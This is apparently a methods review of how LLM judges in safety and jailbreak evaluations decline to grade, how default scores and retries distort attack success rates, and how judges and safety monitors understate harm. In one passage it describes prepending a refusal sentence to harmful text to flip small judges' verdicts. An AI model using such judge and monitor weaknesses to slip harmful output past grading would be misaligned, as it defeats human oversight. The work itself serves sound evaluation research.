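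## Two studies that relabelled what the judge declined

When a judge declines to grade an answer, a researcher can still get a label from another judge or from a person. *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) labelled the declined answers by hand. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) sent its declined answers to a second Claude model first and labelled the rest by hand. Both methods fill gaps in the data but leave different answers labelled by different graders.

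### 34 declined answers in English and Somali

Dahir tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in English also refuse them in Somali. Four small open models (Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Aya 23) each received the same 100 harmful prompts in both languages, which produced 800 answers. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that declined about a quarter of the COVID-19 passages in the test by Bellibatlu and colleagues. It had to label each answer "refused", "complied" or "unclear". "Unclear" covers answers that are empty, off-topic, incoherent or in the wrong language.

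Sonnet declined to grade 34 of the 800 answers (4.25%), each with the `stop_reason` "refusal". Dahir labelled these by hand and marked them in the data as human-labelled. Four other calls failed for technical reasons, and Dahir resent them.

All 12 of the declined English answers were refusals. Of the 22 declined Somali answers, 2 were refusals, 3 were compliances and 17 were unclear. So 31 of the 34 declined answers contained no harmful help, and the harmful requests, rather than the answers, probably triggered most of the declines. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a study of a Brazilian Portuguese model, describes a clear case in which a Claude judge declined two of six safety questions whatever the answer was. The original report averaged the other four without mentioning that two were missing.

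The declined answers in Dahir's study were harmful only slightly more often than the rest. Three of the 34 were compliances (9%), compared with 48 of the 766 that Sonnet graded (6%), and with so few declined answers the difference could easily be due to chance. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, by contrast, a second judge labelled most of the declined answers harmful.

Dahir does not break the declines down by subject. Fifteen of the 100 prompts concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the area that Sonnet 4.5's filters target. These prompts account for 120 of the 800 answers. If all the declines came from this group, the judge declined to grade 28% of those 120 answers.

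### What the hand labels change

Dahir's published counts include the hand labels, so subtracting them shows what other treatments would have produced. These figures pool the four models, with 400 answers in each language:

| Treatment of the 34 declines | Refused, English | Refused, Somali | Gap | Complied, Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the hand labels | 94.75% | 24.25% | 70.5 points | 7.5% |
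| Drop them | 94.6% | 25.1% | 69.5 points | 7.1% |
| Count them as refusals | 94.75% | 29.25% | 65.5 points | 6.75% |
| Count them as compliances | 91.75% | 23.75% | 68 points | 12.25% |

Counting the judge's declines as refusals, an easy mistake given Anthropic's marker, would not have changed the English rate, because the 12 English answers the judge declined to grade were refusals. But it would have added 20 false refusals in Somali and narrowed the gap by five points.

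The main finding does not depend on the hand labels. Even if all the English answers the judge declined to grade were non-refusals and all the Somali ones were refusals, the gap would still be 62.5 points.

The hand labels matter more for harmful compliance, which is much rarer. Dropping the declined answers would lose 3 of the 30 Somali compliances. If the declined answers were left unlabelled, the Somali compliance rate could be anywhere from 6.75% to 12.25%, and the English rate from 5.25% to 8.25%. These ranges overlap, so Dahir could not have said which language produced more compliances in this sample. The hand labels give 30 in Somali and 21 in English, still a small difference. Dahir also reread the 30 Somali compliances and found that only nine were coherent passages mainly in Somali, all from Gemma.

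How the declined answers are treated could matter far more for a single model than the pooled figures suggest. Dahir gives the hand labels by language but not by model. If Aya produced all 20 of the Somali answers that the judge declined to grade but that were not refusals, counting them as refusals would raise Aya's Somali refusal rate from 5% to 25%.

### Who checked the hand labels?

Nobody else checked the 34 hand labels. Dahir checked the judge by labelling a sample of 80 answers. The judge had declined to grade six of them, and their labels matched on the other 74. However, the review sheet showed Dahir the judge's label and reason, and only six of the 74 answers were compliances. Dahir acknowledges that the perfect agreement mostly reflects how easy the answers were to tell apart.

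One person translated the prompts, checked the judge and labelled what it had declined. Dahir names this as a limitation and plans to add a judge from another company and a second native speaker, who will label answers blind. Outsiders can't review the labels for now, because Dahir keeps the raw answers private in case they contain harmful content. They would have to rerun the study with a different judge, because Anthropic has retired Sonnet 4.5, and the new judge might decline different answers.

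*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) used a blind check. One author labelled 100 answers in shuffled order without seeing the model's name or the judges' verdicts. The sample was deliberately weighted towards answers that judges were likely to get wrong. The author agreed with the two judges on 81 (91%) of the 89 answers where they agreed with each other. The harder sample probably explains part of the difference from Dahir's 100%, but hiding the verdicts may explain some of it too.

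### A second Claude judge, then a person

Karne studied safety monitors, separate programs that check requests and flag those a model should not answer. A monitor adds nothing when the model refuses anyway, so Karne wanted to know whether monitors catch the requests that a model would answer. Karne used 647 harmful requests, each in an indirect, a direct and a blunt version, and collected eight answers to every version from the open model Gemma 4 31B. The resulting 15,528 answers all needed labels.

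Claude Opus 5 labelled each answer as complied, refused or deflected, where "deflected" means that the model engaged with the request but gave nothing usable. If Opus 5 declined, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, received the same judge prompt. Karne labelled by hand whatever was left, without seeing which of the three versions an answer belonged to. (If the request itself was visible, though, its wording would often have given the version away.)

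Karne counts a request as answered if at least one of the eight answers complied. By this measure, Gemma answered 340 of the indirect requests but only 12 of the blunt ones. Every monitor caught refused requests more often than answered ones.

Karne describes the labelling but doesn't say how many answers Opus 5 declined to grade, or how many of those Opus 4.8 then labelled, so readers can't tell how much of the result depends on each grader. If Opus 5 declined as often as Sonnet did in Dahir's study, about 660 answers needed another grader, but the true number could be far lower or higher.

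Karne repeated the experiment with a second target model, Qwen3-32B, and this time counted as refusals any answers that the judge declined to label. Karne reports 482 answered requests in the indirect version, 114 in the direct version and 27 in the blunt version, and describes these totals as lower bounds.

Declines affect these totals less than they would affect an ordinary average, because the judge needs to find only one compliant answer in eight. If Qwen complied in six of its eight answers to a request, the judge would have to decline to grade all six for the request to be counted as refused, whereas one decline could be enough if Qwen complied only once. The undercount therefore mainly affects requests that Qwen rarely complied with and subjects on which the judge declines nearly everything.

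Another total in the same table could be too high or too low, so it is not a lower bound. Karne counts 470 requests that Qwen refused in the blunt version but answered in a softer one. If the judge declined to grade a harmful answer to the blunt version, the request could be wrongly counted as refused and included in the 470. If the judge declined to grade an answer to the softer version, the request could be wrongly left out.

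Relabelling could also affect the comparison of monitors. Text that makes a judge decline may come from the same openly dangerous requests that monitors catch easily. Moving these requests from the answered group to the refused group would make monitors look better on refused requests and worse on answered ones, which would exaggerate the study's main finding. The size of this effect depends on the number of declines.

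### Requests lost before the test began

Karne also lost some of the original 714 requests before they reached any target model. Claude wrote the alternative versions, with Opus 5 again tried first and Opus 4.8 as the fallback. Karne dropped 29 requests, mostly about biology, because Claude would not rewrite them, and another 38 for other reasons, such as versions that were too similar to each other.

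These 29 requests don't lower the judge's coverage, because there were never any answers to grade. Gemma answered 340 of 647 indirect requests, or 53%. Adding the 29 back would put the rate between 50% and 55%, so their effect on the overall result is small. But losing 4% of requests overall can remove much of one subject. Karne reports results for eight categories of harm, none of which is specific to biology, so the study gives little idea of how well monitors handle biology.

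### What a fallback judge can and cannot fix

A fallback judge helps only if it will grade what the first judge declined, and two models from one company may decline the same text. Karne's fallback is Opus 4.8. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models turn down requests, Anthropic's filters kept Opus 4.8 from giving a usable label for 5 of 100 answers.

This probably matters most in biology. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested whether models could screen biological sequences for danger, using 100 stand-ins for toxins and 100 harmless sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to screen 57 of the toxin items and Opus 4.8 declined 71. With only 100 such items, the two models must have declined at least 28 of the same ones, so using Opus 4.8 as a fallback could have recovered at most 29 of Sonnet's 57. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none, but using a smaller model as the fallback gives the most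 difficult items to a less capable grader.

A judge from another company is less likely to share the same gaps, but may apply a different standard. That difference may not matter much for typical answers. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) compared two judges with human labels on 185 answers to harmful requests. One judge matched the human label on whether an answer was unsafe 178 times, and the other 177 times. They matched the human label on whether the target model had refused 182 and 183 times, respectively.

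Agreement can be much lower for some target models. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a study of models that fetch web pages, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same answers for harm on a five-point scale, with 3 or more counted as harmful. They agreed on every answer from Mistral 7B but on only 80% of those from Llama 3.1 8B, which often wrote borderline text. Raising the threshold to 4 lowered the average harm rate across seven models from 74.5% to 59.5%, so a modest difference in strictness between two judges could change many verdicts.

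A fallback judge can change a single attack success rate by no more than the share of answers it grades, so one that grades 5% of them can move the rate by at most five points. Comparisons between attacks are easier to distort. In the earlier example of attacks A and B, a fallback would grade 30 of A's 100 answers and none of B's, so any difference between the judges would look like a difference between the attacks.

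Declines can also be spread unevenly across target models. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) used Claude Mythos 5.1 as a second grader for 450 attempts at molecular cloning tasks, a routine kind of laboratory work. Six models made 75 attempts each. Mythos declined to grade 63 attempts (14%): one by Claude Opus 5.5 and 12 or 13 by each of the other five models. The researchers left the declined attempts out of the comparison between graders, and the published scores did not depend on Mythos. If the scores had depended on it, a fallback would have graded about a sixth of the attempts by every model except Opus, the only one from Anthropic.

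Researchers can estimate how differently the two judges grade by having the fallback regrade a sample of answers that the first judge graded. If the fallback labels many more of them harmful, it may also be labelling more of the declined answers harmful than the first judge would have. This check is only partial, because the judges may differ more on the declined answers, which are often about more sensitive subjects.

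### The cost of labelling by hand

A person can label text that every available judge declines, and 34 labels take little work, but the approach scales badly. At Dahir's decline rate, someone would have had to read about 1,300 answers from Karne's two target models combined. By comparison, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) paid OpenAI about five dollars for 2,000 GPT-5 labels in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*.

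The labeller may also need particular knowledge. Only someone who reads Somali could have reliably labelled 22 of Dahir's 34 answers. It may take a biologist to say whether the instructions in an answer about a pathogen would help anyone, and such answers are among those a Claude judge is most likely to decline.

People who label these answers also have to read harmful material. Karne hired two annotators for a separate check of the judge, paid them market rates and warned them beforehand about the content. They could skip items or stop at any time, and their instructions were to read only as far as they needed and to take breaks. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, one student labelled 400 answers, most of which the judges rated harmful. The researchers recommend restricting access to such text and supporting the people who work with it.

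Labelling only the declined answers can bias the labeller, who knows that a judge declined every one and may expect them to be harmful. Mixing in answers that the judge did grade, and hiding which are which, would avoid this and also show whether the labeller is stricter or more lenient than the judge.

### Studies that report no declines

Some researchers have used closed models to judge thousands of answers and mentioned no declines. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, used Claude Opus 4.7 to label 7,376 answers from two target models as comply, refuse or ambiguous, and another 2,000 from a third. Agnihotri and colleagues used GPT-5 to label 2,000 answers as refusals or non-refusals.

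Much of this text was harmless. Of Lee and Kondor's 461 prompts, 161 were harmful, so 2,576 of the 7,376 answers (35%) responded to a harmful request. The two models complied with 39.5% and 73.8% of the harmful prompts before Lee and Kondor applied their safety method. If those rates hold for all the answers, roughly 1,460 of the 7,376, or a fifth, complied with a harmful request. Lee and Kondor also cut the answers off at 128 tokens, or about 100 words. In the other set of 2,000, half of the prompts were harmful.

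Still, the answers contained enough harmful text for declines to show up. If Opus 4.7 had declined to grade answers to harmful requests as often as Sonnet 4.5 did in Dahir's study, it would have declined about 110 of the 2,576. Dahir's answers contained far less harmful help, since only 51 of the 800 complied. The amount of harmful text is therefore a poor guide to how often a judge declines. The subjects of the requests and the filters on each model probably matter more.

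In the study by Agnihotri and colleagues, 1,000 of the 2,000 answers were responses to harmful prompts, and half of the 20 systems tested were models edited to suppress refusals. They instructed the judge, GPT-5, to decide only whether the target model had refused, not to assess harm. This is easier than grading harm, but the judge still had to read the same text. They report 2,000 requests to GPT-5 for the 2,000 answers, which suggests that they did not resend any.

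Neither study describes what its program stored when no label came back, so a count of zero is not confirmed for either. In Lee and Kondor's data, a decline recorded as "ambiguous" would have lowered the harmful compliance rate, because ambiguous answers count in the total but not as compliances. In the GPT-5 study, a program could have recorded the judge's own refusal as the label "refusal". Agnihotri and colleagues compared GPT-5 with two people on 200 answers and found a correlation of about 0.98, but they correlated the number of refusals per model, so errors in opposite directions could cancel out.

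A study can account for missing verdicts in a sentence or two. *FaithfulBench* (2026), which tests how models advise religious users, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 returned verdicts for 99,898 of 99,900 items. When the judge gave an empty reply, the researchers resubmitted the item with the same settings, and only Gemini scored the remaining two. The text was mostly harmless, so the high coverage shows little about how Opus would handle dangerous answers.

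*Before Retrieval Begins* gives only half of this information. Gemini scored all 400 answers in a sample used to check the main judge, GPT-4o, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 369. The researchers do not explain why the other 31 scores are missing. Gemini agreed with GPT-4o on 89.8% of the answers, and Claude agreed with GPT-4o on 92.1% of those it scored. Claude therefore appears to agree slightly more, but its agreement over all 400 answers could be anywhere from 85% to 93%. Declines could have caused the gaps, but so could formatting failures. In a separate task in the same study, Claude gave no readable output for 13 of 147 items, and Gemini gave none for 7.

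## Programs that turn a missing verdict into a score

When a judge returns no usable verdict, some grading programs record a score anyway. This *default score* goes into the same column as the judge's real verdicts, so the judge appears to have graded everything. Three papers describe such defaults: *TriEval* (Srikantha, Singh and colleagues, 2026), *Residual Paving* (Hinkley and Najafirad, 2026) and *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026).

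| Study | Judge | What triggers the default | Value recorded | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srikantha and colleagues | Claude Haiku | No number in the reply | 0.1 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1 | Not reported |
| Hinkley and Najafirad | GPT-5.4 mini | The service rejects the prompt as invalid | HARMFUL | Not reported |
| Indira Saravanan and Fraser, reason for refusal | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Empty label | "other" | 4% of 4,065 |
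| Indira Saravanan and Fraser, harmful content conveyed | Claude Opus 4.7 | Empty label | "false" | 5% of 6,920 |

None of the three papers reports that a judge declined to grade. Some of the empty labels in the last two rows may be declines, but the paper doesn't explain why they are empty.

### How far a default moves the average

Suppose 100 texts have a true mean toxicity of 0.5. The judge scores 90 of them correctly but declines the ten worst, which each deserve 0.9. If the program records 0.1 for each of those ten, the total falls from 50 to 42 and the mean from 0.5 to 0.42. With D declined texts out of N, the error is:

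recorded mean − true mean = (D/N) × (default score − true mean of the declined texts)

In the example, this is 10/100 × (0.1 − 0.9) = −0.08. Dropping the ten texts would give a mean of 0.46, which is closer to the truth. Based on the 90 real scores alone, the mean could be anywhere from 0.41 to 0.51, so the default puts the result near the bottom of the range.

A HARMFUL default can cause the opposite error. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are harmful, and the judge declines to grade ten answers because the requests concern a dangerous topic. Nine of those ten answers are refusals by the target model, and one is harmful. Recording all ten as HARMFUL gives an attack success rate of 29%, nine points too high, while recording them as harmless gives 19%, one point too low.

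A default is accurate only if it matches the average of the declined items, and that average varies widely between studies. In Dahir's study, a HARMFUL default would have been wrong for 31 of the 34 declined answers. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's, a harmless default would have been wrong for 167 of 240, going by the second judge's labels.

### Did TriEval's default ever replace a decline?

Srikantha and colleagues asked four models for insults, threats, hate speech and similar text. Their scoring code searches each answer for ten phrases, including "I can't", "I'm sorry" and "harmful". If it finds one, it records 0.05 without calling the judge, Claude Haiku. Otherwise it sends the answer to Haiku, which must reply with a decimal number in at most ten tokens, or about seven words. The code takes the first number in the reply, or records 0.1 if there isn't one. Since 0.5 means "moderately harmful"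 on this scale, a text that Haiku declined to grade would be recorded as nearly harmless.

All four models refused every request, so Haiku, the judge, had little or no toxic text to decline. According to the paper, the code scored the refusals automatically, without the judge, but the published averages show that some were not scored this way. If every refusal had contained one of the ten phrases, all four models would have averaged exactly 0.05. Only Haiku, which was also a target model, had that average. Llama 3 and Gemma 2 averaged 0.060, and Mistral 7B averaged 0.085.

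The paper attributes these differences to style, because Mistral's refusals were longer and more apologetic. However, the code gives every refusal with a matching phrase the same 0.05, whatever its length, so the higher scores must have come from answers without a matching phrase. The paper quotes a refusal by Gemma that contains none of the ten phrases and would therefore have gone to the judge.

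The default score of 0.1 could explain the averages exactly, but the averages can't show whether it was ever used, because Haiku can also return 0.1 as a real verdict. If two in ten answers from Llama and Gemma and seven in ten from Mistral received 0.1, and the rest received 0.05, the averages would be 0.060 for Llama and Gemma and 0.085 for Mistral.

If it was, the cause was more likely a formatting failure than a refusal to grade. In the paper's test of factual knowledge, Haiku wrote explanations instead of the single letter the prompt asked for. The parser marked all its answers wrong, even though the one shown in the paper is correct. If Haiku also explained its toxicity scores, it could have reached the ten-token limit before giving a number.

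The phrase search could cause larger errors when the target model complies. If the model writes a page of abuse and adds a warning that such language is harmful, the code finds the word "harmful" and records a score of 0.05. The code never sends the answer to the judge, so even a perfect judge would not prevent this error.

### Which findings survive the empty labels?

Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested whether models are more likely to answer harmful questions when given documents. They asked five open models the same 346 questions under four conditions: no documents, a document that contained the answer, documents on the same topic but without the answer, and unrelated documents. This produced 6,920 answers.

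Claude Opus 4.7 compared each answer with a summary of the harmful content and returned "true" if the answer conveyed it. About 346 labels came back empty, and the researchers counted them as "false". Claude may have declined to grade these answers, because every judge prompt contained a harmful question and a summary of the harmful answer, even when the target model had refused. Technical failures can also leave a label empty, and the paper does not report the provider's markers that could distinguish them from declines.

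The "false" default can only lower the rate at which models appear to convey harmful content. That rate was about 24% across all models and conditions, and it could have been as high as 29% if every empty label should have been "true". The effect on a single condition could be much larger. If all the empty labels came from the condition where a document contained the answer, they would make up 20% of its labels.

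The empty labels do not reverse the main comparison. On average, the models conveyed the harmful content in 66% of answers when a document contained it, and in 17% when they had no documents. Even if every empty label belonged to the condition without documents and should have been "true", the 17% would rise only to 37%.

A less secure result is that models that made better use of documents on harmless questions conveyed less harmful content, with a correlation of −0.70 across the five models. The correlation would disappear if 204 of the empty labels belonged to Phi-4 in the condition where a document contained the answer, and all 204 should have been "true". Such extreme clustering is unlikely, and a count of empty labels for each model and condition would show whether it occurred.

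The study's other default matters less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sorted 4,065 refusals by reason (safety, lack of information, or other), and the researchers filed about 160 empty labels under "other". They reread answers in that category and found that most could count as safety refusals, so the published share of safety refusals is probably slightly low. Neither default affects the study's main harmfulness rates, which come from three trained classifiers.

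### One default with opposite effects

Hinkley and Najafirad studied whether a model can be changed to stop refusing one set of requests while still refusing others. GPT-5.4 mini labeled each answer HARMFUL or one of four kinds of harmless, and a program reduced these five labels to refusal or non-refusal. When the service rejected a prompt as invalid, the program recorded HARMFUL. The paper does not define an invalid prompt, so these rejections could include safety blocks, technical errors or both.

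HARMFUL seems like a cautious default, but its effect depends on the request. An answer with this label presumably counts as a non-refusal. For requests that the model should keep refusing, the default therefore makes the method look worse. For requests that the model should stop refusing, a non-refusal is a success, so the same default makes the method look better. (The program also applies some correction rules after the default, which may change a few of these labels.)

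There are only 98 harmful requests that the model should keep refusing, so a single default verdict can move its refusal rate by one percentage point. The original model refused 80 of them and the changed model 64. If the service rejected some prompts because of the request itself, both models would have received HARMFUL for those items, and the default would not have caused the gap. The default is more likely to distort the comparison if the service rejected the prompt containing one model's answer but accepted the prompt containing the other's.

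A second judge, Qwen3-4B, which the researchers ran locally, provides a partial check. It gave the same label as GPT-5.4 mini on 97.97% of 4,392 answers and a different one on the other 89. If the comparison included the default labels, most harmless answers that the program wrongly recorded as HARMFUL should be among those 89. But the errors may have been concentrated in a small group of answers. The macro-F1 score, which weights rare and common labels equally, was only 0.761, so the two judges probably agreed much less often on the rarer labels.

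### What retries can hide

Hinkley and Najafirad also had their program retry up to eight times when it could not read the judge's output. Retrying works well when failures are random. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of failing, only about 0.2% of items will still lack a label after nine attempts. But retrying does not help with items that the judge always declines.

Retries can also make an uncertain judge look decisive. Suppose a judge responds to the same harmful answer with an apology 60% of the time, "harmful" 20% of the time and "harmless" 20% of the time. A program that retries until it gets a label will almost always get one, and that label will be "harmless" half the time. The data will show an ordinary verdict, even though the judge usually declines to give one.

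### When a judge's failure counts as the target model's refusal

RefusalBench, the test of biology prompts described earlier, shows how a faulty judge can change a refusal rate. Weidener and colleagues used three judges to sort answers into five categories: compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal and non-responsive, which covers answers that are off-topic, cut off or without real content. The program uses the majority label. If all three judges disagree, it uses the most restrictive of their labels, and it ranks "non-responsive" as the most restrictive category.

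The researchers chose judges from NVIDIA, Cohere and AI21, none of which had a model in the original test, so that no judge would grade answers from its own company's model. When they later added an NVIDIA model to the test, they graded its answers with the AI21 judge and a new one from Meta.

The follow-up test of different system prompts used a different panel because of problems with API availability. AI21's Jamba 1.5 Large stayed on, and Writer's Palmyra X5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B replaced the other two judges. The replacements were chosen because they were available, not because they were better judges.

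With Palmyra as the grader, 1,335 of 2,298 answers (58.1%) were recorded as non-responsive, compared with 17.3% for Jamba and 10.5% for Llama on the same answers. The researchers inspected the affected answers and found long technical responses from Mistral Large 3, Amazon Nova Pro and DeepSeek R1. The paper describes the problem both as a label that Palmyra returned and as a parsing failure, so it is unclear whether Palmyra returned the label or the program wrote it as a default. Nothing in the paper shows that Palmyra declined to grade the answers.

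Under the voting rule, Palmyra's label alone could decide some results. If Jamba labelled an answer "compliance", Llama labelled it "partial compliance" and Palmyra labelled it "non-responsive", the rule resolved the three-way disagreement as "non-responsive". The researchers' original count treated that result as a refusal by the target model, even if the model had written pages of technical help.

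They therefore changed the count for the follow-up so that only direct and indirect refusals qualified. For DeepSeek R1, the paper gives rates under both counts:

| DeepSeek R1's instructions | Refusal rate, original count | Refusal rate, new count |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 93.3% | 15.0% |
| Told to refuse when in doubt | 77.2% | 31.1% |

Under the new count, telling R1 to be careful made it refuse more often, as one would expect. The original count had suggested that it made R1 refuse less often. The researchers disclose the change and publish both sets of figures.

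In the new count, each rate is still a share of 180 answers, so an answer with the final label "non-responsive" now counts as a non-refusal by default. With no system prompt, 141 of R1's 180 answers have this label. From the labels alone, we can tell only that R1's refusal rate was between 15.0% and 93.3%. The researchers' inspection supports a figure near the low end, but the paper does not say how many answers they read.

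Palmyra's failures barely affected the results for the Claude models. When a provider's filter blocked an answer, there was no text to judge, so the program recorded a direct refusal without running the judges. Of the 3,600 answers planned for the follow-up, 2,298 went to the judges. The remaining 1,302 match the number of refusals implied by the published rates for the two Claude models combined, so blocks apparently account for all of those refusals.

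The study measures whether researchers get answers to their questions, so it is reasonable to count a blocked answer as a refusal by default. The same rule would be wrong if the filter had blocked the judge, because it would record a decline by the judge's provider as a refusal by the target model.

The main RefusalBench results have a related problem, because the paper defines its refusal rate in three ways. The methods section counts direct refusals and non-responsive answers, the results section counts direct and indirect refusals, and the supplement says the main test counted all three kinds of answer. The overall rates are similar, at 30.4%, 30.2% and 31.5%, because only 1.3% of answers in the main test were non-responsive.

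The choice of definition can matter much more for a single model. DeepSeek R1's refusal rate on prompts about ordinary human proteins is 0.4% in the results section and 11.9% in the supplement, probably because the two sections define refusal differently. The paper reports that R1's refusals were concentrated in programming tasks. Under the definition in the results section, only about two of R1's 705 answers were refusals, too few to establish a pattern, so the analysis of programming tasks probably counted non-responsive answers. Some of those may have been long answers that were cut off.

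### What a log must contain

To undo a default, a reader needs at least three numbers besides the published mean for each group in a comparison: the number of items (N), the number of defaults (D) and the value of the default. The mean of the real verdicts is then:

(N × recorded mean − D × default score) / (N − D)

For the toxicity example, this gives (100 × 0.42 − 10 × 0.1) / 90 = 0.46, and the same numbers give the bounds of 0.41 and 0.51. Srikantha et al. and Hinkley & Najafirad publish the value of their default but not how often the program used it. Indira Saravanan & Fraser publish both, but don't break the count down by model or condition.

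These totals are enough to correct an average, but not to find out why verdicts are missing or to grade the items again. For that, the log needs the following for every item:

- the answer that the judge read, or an identifier for a restricted copy if the text is too dangerous to publish
- the judge's unedited reply and the exact name of the model that wrote it
- the provider's error code or block marker
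- the outcome of every attempt, including retries
- each judge's own label, if several judges vote
- the final value and where it came from: a judge, a phrase search, a default or a person

The source of the value needs its own column because a default of 0.1 looks the same as a real verdict of 0.1. Leaving the verdict blank in the log and applying any default during the analysis is better still, because a reader can then change the default and recalculate the result.

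The fields that Weidener and colleagues list for each row include the target model's answer, the final label and a measure of agreement between the judges, but not each judge's label. With these fields alone, a reader could regrade the answers but could not remove Palmyra's votes and recount the rest.

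## Verdicts that understate the harm

A judge can grade every answer in a test and still produce an attack success rate far below the true one by labeling harmful answers as harmless. Researchers can't detect these errors from the share of answers graded, so they have to compare the judge's labels with human ones.

### Precision and recall

*Precision* is the share of a judge's "harmful" verdicts that people agree with, so low precision means many false alarms. *Recall* is the share of the answers people consider harmful that the judge also flags, so a judge with low recall misses much of the harm.

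Suppose 400 of 1,000 answers are harmful, and the judge has a recall of 0.35 and a precision of 0.9. It flags 0.35 × 400 = 140 of the harmful answers. Since 90% of the answers it flags are harmful, it flags about 156 in total, 16 of them harmless. The published attack success rate is 15.6%, although the true rate is 40%.

In general:

reported rate = true rate × recall / precision

A researcher who knows the judge's precision and recall can calculate the true rate of harmful answers, which here is 15.6% × 0.9 / 0.35, or 40%. But precision depends on how many of the answers are harmful, so a value from one test may not hold in another. This judge wrongly flags about 16 of 600 harmless answers, or 2.6%. If only 40 of 1,000 answers were harmful, it would flag 14 of those and about 25 harmless ones, and its precision would fall to 36%. The measured rate would be 3.9%, close to the true 4%, even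 though the judge missed 26 of the 40 harmful answers.

Softened verdicts can also change which attack looks stronger. Suppose attack A succeeds on 50 of 100 requests and attack B on 40, and the judge raises no false alarms. If A's answers tend to open with a warning, the judge might detect only 30% of A's successes but 60% of B's. The measured success rates would then be 15% for A and 24% for B.

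### The same 596 answers, scored from 3% to 53%

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) measured the precision and recall of four judges on 596 answers from HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark of harmful requests. Three people had labelled each answer, and Gao used the majority label, which makes 270 answers (45%) harmful. The judges were HarmBench's trained classifier and three small open models that Gao prompted to answer "Yes" or "No".

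| Judge | Precision | Recall | Harmful answers missed, of 270 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 7 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, prompted | 0.810 | 0.648 | 95 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 0.940 | 0.174 | 223 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 0.889 | 0.059 | 254 | 3% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published precision and recall. The prompted judges were usually right when they flagged an answer, but two of the three missed most of the harmful answers. A paper that used Qwen2.5-3B as its judge would report a 3% attack success rate, although people consider 45% of the same answers harmful.

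Some of the missed answers may be declines, because even a model that runs locally can refuse to grade. The program took the first token of the reply as the verdict. A refusal would begin with some other word, and Gao doesn't report how many replies did so or how the program recorded them. If it stored them as "No", the recall figures combine declines with softened verdicts.

For part of the study, Gao instead compared the probabilities that the judge gave to "Yes" and "No" as its first token. This calculation always produces a score, even when the judge is about to write neither word. If a judge gives 98% to the opening of an apology, 1.2% to "No" and 0.8% to "Yes", the answer gets a harm score of 0.8 / (0.8 + 1.2), or 0.4, and counts as harmless.

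The classifier's recall of 0.974 is probably close to a best case, because HarmBench's developers built this set of answers to validate it. The classifier did worse in *JailbreakBench* (2024), where it was right on only 78.3% of 300 items (200 jailbreak prompts with their answers and 100 harmless examples) and wrongly flagged many of the harmless examples.

Gao also tested whether harmless additions to a harmful answer could change the verdict. A refusal sentence placed before the unchanged harmful text often made the prompted judges switch to "not harmful", but it almost never affected the classifier. Two human annotators read 80 of the altered answers that had changed a judge's verdict, and the refusal sentence misled one of them twice.

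All of Gao's prompted judges are open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and Gao leaves closed models to future work. The study shows how mild a prompted judge's verdicts can be, but not whether commercial judges have the same problem.

### What kappa measures

Studies of closed judges often report *Cohen's kappa*, which measures how much two graders agree beyond what chance would produce:

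κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. For *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o judge the same 250 answers. One model labelled 21 answers unsafe and the other 19, and they agreed on 95.2% of the answers. Two judges assigning the same numbers of unsafe labels at random would agree 85.3% of the time, so kappa is (0.952 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853), or 0.67.

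By these counts, the two judges agreed that only 14 answers were unsafe and disagreed about 12 others. Most of the 95.2% agreement came from answers that both labelled safe. Raw agreement can therefore be high even when two judges often disagree about which answers are harmful.

Gao reports raw agreement instead of kappa, which is of little use when nearly every item has the same label. The two annotators agreed on 75 of the 80 altered answers (94%), and after discussion they considered all 80 harmful. If one had originally marked two answers as not harmful and the other had marked three different ones, chance agreement would also be 94%, and kappa would be slightly below zero.

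### Where Claude Opus 5 and human annotators disagreed

Karne's study of safety monitors, which used Claude Opus 5 as its main judge, gives the clearest example of softened verdicts from a recent closed model. Two annotators labelled 300 answers without seeing the judge's labels. Their kappa with each other was 0.95, but their kappas with the judge were 0.60 and 0.63.

Most of the disagreements were over answers that the annotators labelled "complied" and the judge labelled "deflected", and almost none were over refusals. Because the study counts a deflection as a failure to answer, Karne concludes that the judge undercounts compliance.

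The annotators and the judge had the same three definitions, so differences in the instructions don't explain the gap. "Complied" covered usable harmful help, even if it was partial or came with caveats, while "deflected" included general information and what the prompt called a "moralizing dodge". The boundary between the two depends on how much detail makes an answer usable, and the judge's threshold was apparently higher than the annotators'.

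The kappa values don't directly show how many answers the judge mislabelled in the full study. Karne chose the 300 answers to cover each label and each level of bluntness, so "deflected" may be more common among them than in the full set. Mislabelling also affects the number of answered requests less than it affects individual answers, because a request counted as answered if the judge recognised just one compliant answer in eight.

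A separate check of harmfulness in the same study also found an error that understated the harm. Karne identified 344 requests that the target model refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were softened. HarmBench's classifier and a second grader, which used GPT-4o-mini, both rated at least one answer harmful for 297 of these requests (86%). The annotators then read 200 answers to such requests. One rated 198 of the answers and judged them all harmful, and the other judged 194 of the 200 harmful.

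The 86% refers to requests, while the annotators rated single answers, so the two results don't measure quite the same thing. Still, requiring two graders to agree is likely to lower recall. If each catches 90% of harmful answers and their errors are independent, only 81% of harmful answers will be caught by both.

### Other closed judges

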